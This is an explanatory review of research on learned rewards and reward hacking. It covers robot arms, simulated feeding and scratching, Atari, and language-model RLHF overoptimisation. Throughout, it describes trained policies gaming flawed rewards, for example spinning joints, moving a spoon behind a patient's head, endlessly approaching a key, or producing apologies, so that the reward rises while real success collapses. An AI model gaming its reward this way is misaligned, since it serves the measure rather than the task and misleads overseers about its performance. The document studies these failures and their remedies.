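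The result for the directly learned reward with 300 triplets is less clear. Tian and colleagues write that RAPL outperformed it "by 75%" with half the data. RAPL reached about 70%, so the directly learned reward could have reached 40% (if RAPL's result was 75% higher) or about 18% (if the directly learned reward's result was 75% lower). The lower figure fits better with their description of the improvement as slight. Either way, RAPL did better with 25 triplets than direct learning did with 300.

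The comparison is a little uneven, because RAPL also had the 10 expert videos to copy. But expert videos and optimal transport were not enough by themselves. Tian and colleagues kept both and swapped in other representations:

- ImageNet features, from the photograph classifier without any further fitting
- R3M, trained on a large collection of first-person videos
- MVP, trained to fill in hidden patches of images, and a version of it adapted to pictures of the task
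- TCC, trained on 500 demonstrations to recognise how far a task has progressed

None of them got past about 10% success. TCC probably failed because a picture with one object at the goal looks closer to the finished task than one with none there, so the reward encouraged pushing the objects one at a time, which the user disliked.

The reverse test, an aligned representation without optimal transport, is missing for the Franka arm. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, ran a similar test in a simpler simulator. They fitted a representation to ranked triplets and rewarded the agent for a small straight-line distance to the goal's representation. The policies did poorly, even though they used 4,000 batches of 32 triplets to fit the representation. They suspect the cause was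 either the simpler distance measure or their training videos, which mixed good and bad attempts by agents of different shapes. RAPL's success may therefore depend on its distance measure as well as on the rankings.

Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames, so in the three-frame example a robot that began with the objects at the goal and finished with them at the start would also score a perfect 0. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, proposed a version that accounts for order. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, listed RAPL among the affected methods and measured how much the problem can hurt performance. They used ten simulated robot tasks, each with one expert video that ran at normal speed for the first fifth and 5 to 10 times faster after that. Policies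 trained on plain optimal transport achieved 4% of the expert's return on average, compared with 50% for policies trained on a reward that required the robot to pass through the stages in order. Their plain version used generic image features, so the result does not test RAPL itself. In the pushing task, ignoring order probably did little harm, since the objects start away from the goal and no rollout can begin with the expert's last frame.

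### What a correlation of 0.38 was worth

Tian and colleagues conclude that the failing reward "does not correlate with the true measure of success", but they report a rank correlation of 0.38 between that reward and the true one, compared with 0.59 for RAPL. They measured the same correlation in two other settings. In the first, a cluttered version of the task, the arm had to group rectangular blocks and ignore cubes and colours. In the second, a Kuka arm trained on rewards fitted to videos of the Franka arm.

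| Reward | Franka, grouping: correlation | Success | Franka, clutter: correlation | Success | Kuka, grouping: correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | About 70% | 0.61 | About 65% | 0.47 | Close to the true reward's |
| Directly learned | 0.38 | Near 0 | 0.26 | At most about 10% | 0.31 | Near 0 |
| Adapted MVP | 0.19 | At most about 10% | 0.11 | At most about 10% | 0.02 | Near 0 |
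| R3M | 0.03 | At most about 10% | −0.17 | At most about 10% | −0.14 | Near 0 |
| ImageNet | −0.09 | At most about 10% | −0.02 | At most about 10% | 0.12 | Near 0 |
| MVP | −0.10 | At most about 10% | 0.08 | At most about 10% | 0.02 | Near 0 |

The two statements concern different data. The table gives the correlation over time within each video, averaged over 100 videos. Tian and colleagues don't say where the videos came from, but if the videos resembled the ranked collection, they included plenty of good attempts. The remark about no correlation refers to the training run, in which the learned reward rose while true success stayed flat. A quantity that hardly varies cannot correlate with anything, so a reward could score 0.38 on the videos and still show no relation to success during training.

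Correlation within a video is also a poor guide to which behaviour training will reinforce. For example, a reward that counts frames has a perfect rank correlation of 1 with the true reward on any video in which the true reward rises steadily. But it gives every attempt of the same length the same total, so it doesn't favour success. The within-video correlation of 0.38 therefore can't serve as ρ in the normal model, which compares whole rollouts.

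The table doesn't establish a correlation threshold for success. Every reward that worked had a correlation of at least 0.47 and every reward that failed had one of at most 0.38, but all three successes belong to RAPL, which also differs from the directly learned reward in its formula and its use of expert videos. The table can't show which of these differences mattered. Finding a threshold would require testing many rewards of the same type on the same task, with different correlations, including several between 0.38 and 0.47. Even then, the threshold might not apply to another task or another set of videos.

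Mattson and colleagues also found that a higher rank correlation didn't guarantee a better policy. They measured correlation across the total rewards of 400 held-out attempts, which is closer to what matters for training, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A reward built from videos sorted into quality grades had a tau of 0.52 and produced a good policy. Another, learned from the typical sequence of frames in mixed-quality videos, had a tau of 0.61, but its policy couldn't bring a single block near the goal. As they point out, a reward can correlate well overall while being wrong in a small region that is critical to the task.

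### Simpler simulations and real arms

A reward learned directly from 150 triplets was competitive when Tian and colleagues tested it in X-Magical, a two-dimensional simulator in which a small agent pushes blocks into a goal zone. One task was to push objects together, as with the Franka arm, and the other was to keep out of a forbidden area. RAPL still did better and matched the true reward's success rates of about 60% and 80%. In the second task, it reached 70% success after 10 epochs, compared with 100 epochs for the true reward.

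Flat shapes on a plain background leave fewer irrelevant features for a network to pick up than a jointed arm over a table, which may explain the difference in results between the simulators. No experiment isolated that cause, and pushing real objects with a jointed arm is also harder to learn. Mattson and colleagues obtained good policies in X-Magical from a directly learned reward with 5,000 preference labels, more than 30 times as many as the 150 triplets. But under those policies, the agent tried to sweep as many blocks as possible into the goal zone in one push, and the reward gave it little incentive to go back for the third block once two were in.

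All these preferences came from programs that knew the true reward. A person might make mistakes, change their mind or care about something the cameras don't show. Tian and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this gap by using a real Franka arm and a real user. The arm could already pick up a cup, place a fork in a bowl and pick up a bag of chips, but often in ways the user disliked, such as gripping the inside of the cup or crushing the chips. The user ranked 20 sets of the arm's attempts for each task. The researchers fitted a reward to those rankings, used it to generate 200 synthetic rankings, and retrained the policy on the synthetic rankings.

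The retraining used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred motion in each comparison more likely and the other less likely, with no reinforcement-learning loop. The user then judged the arm's behaviour in 15 new arrangements of each task:

| Task | Before retraining | Directly learned, 20 rankings | Directly learned, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand, no learned reward |
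|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Fork | 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Chip bag | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 60% |

With 20 rankings, the directly learned reward helped a little on one task, made no difference on another and made results worse on the third. With 60, it matched the hand-made rankings on the cup but still didn't help with the chip bag. A single attempt changes the success rate by nearly seven percentage points, so differences of 10 points between methods mean little. But the gap between RAPL and direct learning from the same 20 rankings is at least 30 points on every task.

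These results support the claim that RAPL needs less data from a real user. They don't reproduce the failure seen in the simulator, because the policy never trained for hundreds of epochs to raise its score on the learned reward. Better data and larger networks haven't removed the underlying problem either. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) found that three recent robot reward models give high scores to behaviour that human evaluators reject.

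## Reaching, feeding and scratching with rewards that pass their tests

A shortage of data does not seem to fully explain why the Franka arm's reward failed, even though Tian and colleagues fitted it to only 150 rankings. In an earlier study, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues fitted rewards that predicted held-out comparisons well, but policies trained on those rewards still did badly. The final version appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification*. Before this study, the evidence for this problem in preference learning was mostly anecdotal.

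### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

The main experiment used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves its fingertip to a target on a plane. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food pieces to a patient's mouth without spilling them. In Itch Scratching, a robot repeatedly scratches one spot on a person's arm. The developers of each simulator had already written a true reward. Tien and colleagues used it to label comparisons and evaluate the finished policies, but not to train them.

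They trained a good policy on the true reward and then replaced some of its actions with random ones to get rollouts of varying quality. The largest dataset compared 324 rollouts with one another, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. The data contain less information than 52,326 independent comparisons would, because error-free comparisons all follow from a single ranking of the 324 rollouts. That ranking carries at most about 2,240 bits, roughly six times as much as the Franka rankings.

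Tien and colleagues trained a reward network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units until its error on held-out comparisons stopped falling. They then used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a policy on the learned reward for a million time steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The learned rewards ordered between 93% and 98% of test pairs correctly, depending on the task.

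| Task | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 1% | 97% |

Only Itch Scratching shows near-total failure like the Franka arm's. In Feeding, the robot failed in 40% of attempts, although the same algorithm could solve the task almost perfectly.

### The failing policy gets the higher score

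The right-hand column shows that the algorithm could learn all three tasks within a million steps. Tien and colleagues also scored both policies with the learned reward, and the failing policy got the higher total in every task. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4.

Training had therefore not simply got stuck, because the algorithm had found something far better than the good policy by the only measure it had. (Some other policy might score above 45 and also reach the target. Nothing in the learned reward would steer training towards that one in particular.)

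The same check gave the opposite result for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With the largest dataset, the good policy scored higher under the learned reward than the one training had produced, so the failure came from the reinforcement learning. Comparing only the two policies' true scores could not have shown this difference between HalfCheetah and Reacher.

### Spinning, overshooting and moving the joints

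To see where the scores came from, Tien and colleagues measured how much the learned reward changes with each input and how widely each input varies during a rollout. An input with a small weight can still dominate the total reward if the policy can make it very large.

In Reacher, the learned reward rose slightly with the speed at which the arm's two links rotated, although the true reward does not depend on rotation speed. The trained policy spun the arm very fast, at speeds that the fitting data did not contain. As a made-up illustration, suppose the learned reward falls by 1 per unit of distance from the target and rises by 0.01 per unit of rotation speed, and the target is never more than 1 unit away. If the speed stays below 5 in the fitting data, the bonus is at most 0.05 per step and rarely changes which rollout ranks higher. At a speed of 200, the bonus is 2 per step, which is more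 than the arm could gain by reaching the target.

In Feeding, the misleading input was relevant to the task. The network received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as three signed numbers, but the true reward depends on the distance, which has no sign. Suppose the spoon starts at −30 cm along one axis, with the mouth at 0. A reward that increases along this axis ranks every rollout correctly as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. But the reward keeps increasing past the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

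The reward for Itch Scratching put weight on the commands to the robot's joints, so certain joint movements earned reward whether or not they scratched anything. The first version of the study, with 2,000 comparisons, shows the robot hovering without touching the itch. It also describes a different error in Feeding, where the robot learned to seek contact with the patient's head or torso. Successful feeding involves light contact with the mouth and failed attempts may involve none, so contact is a good predictor of which rollout is better.

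### Inputs, labels and network size

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the labels and the network to see which of them caused the failures. They also estimated the distribution shift in each case, by training a second network to tell the reward's fitting data from the finished policy's behaviour. Its outputs give an approximate KL divergence between the two, summed over both directions. (The KL penalty for language models measures distance from the base policy instead.)

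Most of the inputs were distractors, meaning they had no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, 8 of the 13 were distractors, including the two rotation speeds. Removing distractors generally improved the policies, and in Itch Scratching it cut the distribution shift from 18.7 to 8.6. It didn't help in Feeding, where the shift rose from 4.7 to 7.0, because the signed distance is not a distractor and so remained an input.

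The first version of the study replaced the raw measurements with a few hand-made features that corresponded to the terms of the true reward. A weighted sum of these features, fitted to 2,000 comparisons, gave 99.7% success in Feeding and 90.7% in Itch Scratching. Adding the raw measurements back made the policies worse, even though this only added information. The success with hand-made features is encouraging for preference learning but less useful in practice, because anyone who can list the right features has already done much of the work of writing the reward.

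Missing inputs did even more damage. When the reward network could observe the food, the Feeding policy succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When it couldn't, success fell to 4% and the distribution shift rose from 4.7 to 45.7. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but let the food fall on the way. Training on the true reward worked even when the policy itself had no information about the food, since the true reward still counted what reached the mouth. The reward therefore needed this information more than the policy did. (The 97.3% is also far above the 60% of the main experiment, so success in Feeding depends heavily on the details of the set-up.)

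In Itch Scratching, the network failed even though it had all the information it needed. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, at some distance from the previous contact point, without pressing too hard. To recognise one, the network had to combine several measurements. More data, a larger network, error-free labels and the removal of distractors were not enough. When Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred, success rose sharply and the distribution shift fell from 15.6 to 8.6. They suspect that the network had learned simple patterns that hold throughout a rollout, because the weight it gave each input stayed nearly constant over time.

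Label errors also lowered true performance. The simulated user chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so most mistakes were on close pairs, and under 3% of all labels were wrong. In Reacher, adding more of these noisy comparisons produced worse policies. Rewards that were 99.5% accurate on held-out comparisons led to lower success than rewards trained on less data that were 98.5% accurate. Tien and colleagues first explained this by saying that a larger dataset contains a larger share of errors. Their final version reports that the share barely changed (2.7% against 2.9%), so the effect remains largely unexplained.

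Noise and distractors made each other worse. In Feeding, noisy labels raised the distribution shift from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. Distribution shift alone is not a reliable measure of failure, however. With the large Reacher dataset, noise lowered the shift from 7.4 to 6.7.

With 780 comparisons, larger reward networks made the policies worse. With 52,326, only Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, while Reacher improved at first and then did worse than with the smallest network. Test accuracy tended to move with true performance and was more informative here than it was for noisy data.

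Across these experiments, giving the reward network the right inputs raised task success the most. More comparisons raised test accuracy more reliably than they raised task success.

### Correlation before and after training

Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true reward directly, using a distance called EPIC. It first removes differences between two rewards that cannot affect which policy is best, and then computes the Pearson correlation ρ of what remains over a chosen set of behaviour. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so a distance d corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2d². Converting their figures gives:

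| Learned reward | Correlation on the fitting data | Correlation on behaviour from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, error-free labels | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Smaller network | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Larger network | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Feeding, food visible | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.06 | 0.02 |

(The rows form three pairs. Figures in the last column are comparable only within a pair, because the behaviour differs from one experiment to another.)

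The larger network looks slightly better on the fitting data, but its correlation with the true reward is zero on the behaviour that training produced. Someone choosing between the two networks before training would have picked the wrong one.

For noisy labels, the differences are only about 0.02 and come from three seeds, so they are weak evidence. The noisy reward kept a correlation of 0.95 on the new behaviour but still produced a much worse policy. This correlation is computed step by step and can stay high while a small error adds up over a rollout.

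Hiding the food is the only case where the problem was clear from the fitting data, because the correlation was close to zero before policy training began. However, computing this correlation requires the true reward.

### Penalties and further questions

The failing policies had moved away from the data used to fit the reward, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising that movement by subtracting the estimated divergence from the learned reward, with weights from 0.01 to 10. None of the weights helped, and the policies did even worse than before. The network that estimated the divergence stayed fixed during training, so the policy could exploit that network's errors as well as the reward's.

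They also collected new preferences during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done. In each of 50 rounds, they drew 10 rollouts from the current policy, compared them with one another and with the old data, and updated both the reward and the policy. The reward's test error became very low, but true success stayed poor. This casts some doubt on the usual advice to keep collecting labels as the policy changes.

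Tien and colleagues still saw broader data and interactive queries as the most promising remedies. There was some evidence for broader data. When a person controlled the robot and deliberately gave good, middling and bad demonstrations, learning the reward took fewer demonstrations than with synthetic rollouts. But adding raw measurements to the hand-made features still lowered performance.

Later results on interactive queries suggest that the choice of query matters a great deal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with deliberate spurious correlations. In some of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves. If every good rollout ends with the agent standing at the goal, still water predicts success perfectly, but the water also becomes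 still if the agent stops anywhere else.

Two standard ways of choosing informative comparisons were often no better than ordinary preference learning. On the simplest grid, one of them averaged a true return of 7.3, against 12.9 for the ordinary method. Chen and colleagues got 18.1 by inserting each new rollout into a complete ranking of the earlier ones. The averages differed mostly because some methods learned the spurious goal on more of the five random seeds than others. Chen and colleagues' method had the highest average on most tasks, but the statistical evidence is weak with so few seeds.

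Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success by starting from a flawed hand-written reward and learning a correction to it. Their method compares the current policy's rollouts with those of a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good. It discourages changes to the reward where the original already agrees with the preferences. Where the two disagree, it favours lowering the score of the worse rollout over raising that of the better one. They tested this in four simulators, including the traffic task in which cars block the on-ramps. Other methods that collected preferences during training often produced policies whose true performance oscillated or fell as preferences accumulated.

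The second part was essential, because with the usual fitting method the correction also raised the reward for the reference policy's mediocre actions, and performance became less stable. Tien and colleagues had also compared new rollouts with old ones, so the restricted correction, or the hand-written starting point, may explain why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did better. However, the preferences they used came from the simulators' true rewards, and in the insulin task, continued training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

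A robot can also ask about what its earlier teaching left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) sorts the features of a task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The method keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. The next comparisons then focus on the poorly taught features. In simulation, this gave 13.0% more true reward than standard query selection after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about also helped.

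The rewards in that study were weighted sums of known features, the setting where Tien and colleagues had already obtained good policies from preferences. Merker and colleagues therefore show how to reach a good reward with fewer questions, but provide less evidence about networks that must learn the features themselves. Their method also performs worse when it puts a feature in the wrong group, because it then discards something the robot had learned correctly.

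The central finding of the 2022 study still holds for such networks. Hwang and colleagues trained an ordinary learned reward for a picking task on data that paired size with colour. It was correct on 98% of held-out comparisons, but on only 54% after they swapped the colours, barely better than guessing. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the reward was usually higher for the wrong object.

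Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 made little difference to standard methods, because every new comparison contained the same coincidence. Adding the reason for each preference raised accuracy after the swap to 82% with 1,000 comparisons and 91% with 2,000. Accuracy still reached 78% when a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons came with a reason. The reasons in these tests were synthetic and always correct, and people's explanations would probably be less consistent.

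Preference data for language models have the same weakness. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites Tien and colleagues for the point that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. In the best-known example, reward models often favour longer answers that are no more helpful. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes remedies that penalise length directly or separate it from quality inside the reward model. Its own method adds selected ties to the training data. If two answers are equally good but one is much longer, labelling them a tie gives the reward model direct evidence that length should not affect the score.

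## Training a fresh policy on a frozen reward

A learned reward that has produced one good policy can fail to produce another. When the reward and policy train together, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, new comparisons can correct the reward's errors as the policy encounters them. A frozen reward keeps all its errors, and a new policy trained on it may also encounter errors that the first policy never encountered.

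The earlier example of the cup and the shelf shows why it matters when comparisons are collected. The reward's only error was to score near-misses slightly above successes, and the most direct way to expose it is to compare a near-miss with a success. Among 1,000 random pairs of rollouts from the base policy, only about 2 contain one of each. After moderate training (β = 0.1), about 150 do. After heavy training (β = 0.005), the number falls to about 4 because successes have almost disappeared. New comparisons are most informative while the policy is still moving towards the error, and a reward frozen before then has been trained on very little data about it.

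### Atari games with and without new comparisons

Christiano and colleagues normally collected 500 comparisons from an untrained Atari policy and spread the rest over the training run. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the policies did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. They attribute this to the reward learned from early comparisons, which captured only part of the true reward. Untrained policies rarely win a point, so the early clips probably contained many missed balls and few winning shots.

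That failure might only mean that the reward lacked data on good play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a harder test using rewards with data from an entire successful run. They trained policies on nine games for 50 million steps each, using expert demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons made by a program that knew the game score. They then froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

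A finished reward should make learning easier, since the new policy doesn't have to deal with the poor early versions. But no game went significantly better than with joint training, and three went much worse:

| Game | Average score, reward and policy trained together | Average score, same algorithm trained on the game score |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
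| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |

In all three games, the frozen reward's score rose during training while the game score collapsed. The published curves show one run per game. Ibarz and colleagues chose these games because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are also rare, so many comparisons are between two clips with no scoring and provide little information.

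The learned rewards generally followed the game score closely over spans of 1,000 steps, but less precisely over 25 steps, the length of one clip. Ibarz and colleagues think that the policies exploited this imprecise timing. Suppose a game gives points for picking up a key. A clip of a pickup usually also shows the approach, so the comparisons don't show which of the two earned the points. If the learned reward is high for the approach, a policy can keep collecting reward until the game ends by repeatedly walking up to the key and backing away.

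During joint training, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting failures of this kind only when they froze the reward.

However, new comparisons can't correct a mistake in what the raters ask for. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the program with human contractors, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the policy became passive. Both problems occurred with joint training.

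### The retraining test

McKinney and colleagues turned the Atari check into a general test of learned rewards. They train a reward and a policy together, freeze the reward, train a randomly initialised policy on it, and measure both policies with the true reward. If the fresh policy does much worse than the original, the learned reward was good enough to guide the original training run but doesn't describe the task.

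McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. They fitted every reward to 2,000 comparisons, collected in 50 rounds, with labels simulated from the true reward. They varied only how long the original policy trained between rounds, for a total of either 1 million or 8 million steps. In each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each. The longer training produced better original policies but worse fresh ones, so judging the rewards by the original policies would have meant picking the wrong setting.

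The likely reason is the mix of clips. With 8 million steps, most of the comparisons were between clips of good running, while with 1 million they covered the range from bad to good more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the 8-million-step reward overfits to good behaviour and gives poor guidance to a fresh policy, which starts out behaving badly. This is still a hypothesis, as they didn't test it by adding comparisons of bad running to the 8-million-step data.

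If they are right, the fresh policy fails because it can't get started, even though the reward might still give good running the highest score. In their other main experiment, the reward's highest scores are in the wrong place. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into two halves, and the task is to stay in the inside half. The original policy spends most of its time inside, so few comparisons involve the outside half. The reward network's values there are more or less arbitrary, and some are higher than any inside.

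McKinney and colleagues calculated the fresh policies in the grid directly from the learned reward, without trial and error, so poor exploration can't explain the failures. With a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about equally well with either reward, so only retraining revealed the difference.

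A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the outside half has 200 squares without data, where a network's values are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 200 values is then about 13.7 on average, above the true maximum of 10. If the five networks' errors are independent, averaging their values lowers the standard deviation to 2.2 and the highest value to about 6.1, so the squares with the highest values are inside again.

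Averaging doesn't correct errors that all the networks share. Christiano and colleagues averaged three networks for the rewards they trained only on early comparisons, and those rewards still produced bad policies. McKinney and colleagues showed the benefit of averaging only in the grid. They also found that training the original policy for longer doesn't have the same effect in every environment. In a smaller grid with a goal in one corner, it did not hurt the fresh policies, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 steps.

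Other retraining tests have had mixed results. *EvIL* (2024) tested rewards learned from demonstrations in four simulated walking tasks. Fresh policies got a negative true reward in one task and stopped improving too early in the other three. Retraining worked much better when the reward learning used several reward networks and reset the policy. The resets may have helped by giving the reward more data on how policies behave early in training, which would fit the HalfCheetah result. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), fresh policies usually did slightly worse than the originals on one walking task and sometimes did better on another.

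Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on their repaired rewards, and these were close to optimal in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators. Longer training improved the pandemic policy further but eventually damaged the insulin policy, so they recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair process used. The damage suggests that even a repaired reward is reliable only near the behaviour it was corrected on.

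### What fresh labels achieve and cost

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of fresh labels on a small language model over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model picked the better answer in place of human labellers. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a new reward and trained the policy on it.

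In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy, but in the fourth it stayed positive at that distance. Some of this improvement came from having more data, since fitting the reward to all 4,000 comparisons gave the best results. But fitting it to only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so using comparisons from a more recent policy helped too. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant.

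Restarting each round from the base policy was the most reliable choice, and it makes every round a kind of retraining test. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy. After that policy over-optimised again in the second round, its average true score never rose above zero. They attribute this to the policy's loss of variety, as the cup example would lead us to expect, because new comparisons contain few examples of good behaviour once it has nearly disappeared.

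Fresh labels do not always fix the problem. Tien and colleagues collected new preferences over 50 rounds, and true success stayed poor. For simple tasks, labelling takes little time or money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips take about 5 hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so their 6,800 comparisons would take about 9 hours. The labels also have to arrive during training. In the Atari experiments, contractors labelled clips about every six hours, and the policy trained for another 1.2 million steps in between. Long answers or expert tasks would take longer to compare, and every new policy would need its own labels.

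### Updating the reward without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that is meant to get some of the benefit without the labels. R2M updates a language model's reward at every training step, using information from inside the policy.

An ordinary reward model takes a prompt and an answer and condenses them into a list of numbers, which a small final layer called the scoring head turns into a score. R2M adds the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy network computes internally for each word. An attention module extracts the useful information from them into a second list, and the scoring head scores a weighted average of the two lists. At the start of training, all the weight is on the reward model's own list. For the larger of the two chat models in the experiments, this weight falls to 60% a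 little before the halfway point and then stays there.

After each policy update, R2M picks the answers with the highest and lowest learned scores from the group the policy wrote for a prompt. It treats the higher-scoring answer as preferred and adjusts the reward with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An additional term spreads out the scores within the group, because they tend to become nearly identical late in training. R2M updates only the attention module and the scoring head, which keeps the extra computation small.

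Hidden states are used because they seem to carry information about reward hacking. Huang and colleagues sorted a chat model's answers by hand into hacked and normal ones. The average similarity of the hidden states was 0.67 among hacked answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but 0.45 between the two groups.

R2M was tested on chat with an 8-billion-parameter model and on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A language-model judge compared each policy's answers with reference answers, and the figures below are the share of comparisons the policy won. The chat figures are adjusted for answer length.

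| Reward used in training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring head updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | Not reported |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M therefore gained about six percentage points over the frozen reward on both tasks, and this gain required both the hidden states and the updates. The reward's accuracy on held-out chat comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

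It is less clear that R2M corrects errors the way fresh labels do. R2M takes its preferences from the reward model's own scores, so if a bad answer gets the highest score in its group, the update reinforces the mistake. This may be why updating the scoring head alone made the summaries worse. R2M's gains could come mainly from the extra information in the hidden states, which would improve the reward even if the policy had not changed.

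The experiments also don't show R2M making training succeed where it would otherwise have failed, since training on the frozen reward already improved on the base policy in both tasks. Huang and colleagues describe a run that collapsed after the policy learned to produce apologies, which earned high scores, but they don't report repeating that run with R2M.

R2M also makes the reward harder to reuse. The reward's score depends on the hidden states of the policy it trained with, and the attention module lowers performance until it has adapted to them. Training a different model on the finished reward would probably require training that module again.

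## Longer training and more preference data in language models

Even a useful learned reward stops helping if training against it goes on long enough. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts against one learned reward, varying the KL penalty so that the policies ended up at different distances from the base policy. People compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. Policies that had moved a little way from the base policy wrote better summaries than it did, but those that had moved much further wrote worse ones. At the far end, the learned reward was anti-correlated with people's preferences, so a higher score predicted a worse summary.

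Tracing such a curve in detail with human labels is expensive because every point needs many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained learned rewards with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each learned reward, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is usually made much larger than the learned reward because real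 human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest learned score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among both 100 and 1,000 answers, a sentence about a tornado had the highest learned score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest learned score described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The average over many questions, however, follows a smooth curve.

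### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in their reinforcement-learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to training length. The base policy's average gold score is 0, and one unit is one standard deviation. Two formulas fit the results:

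$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and from one learned reward to another.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). It falls back to the base policy's level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it is b times d. It falls back to the base policy's level at about 2.7 times that distance. Because KL divergence is d squared, the gains are gone at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

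The two constants, *a* and *b*, correspond to different kinds of error. In the normal model described earlier, noise in the learned reward slows the rise in true reward but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute a shortfall in *a* to such noise. They think *b* comes mostly from answers unlike those used to fit the reward. For example, if longer answers were always better in the fitting data, the learned reward may keep rising with length even when answers are already too long.

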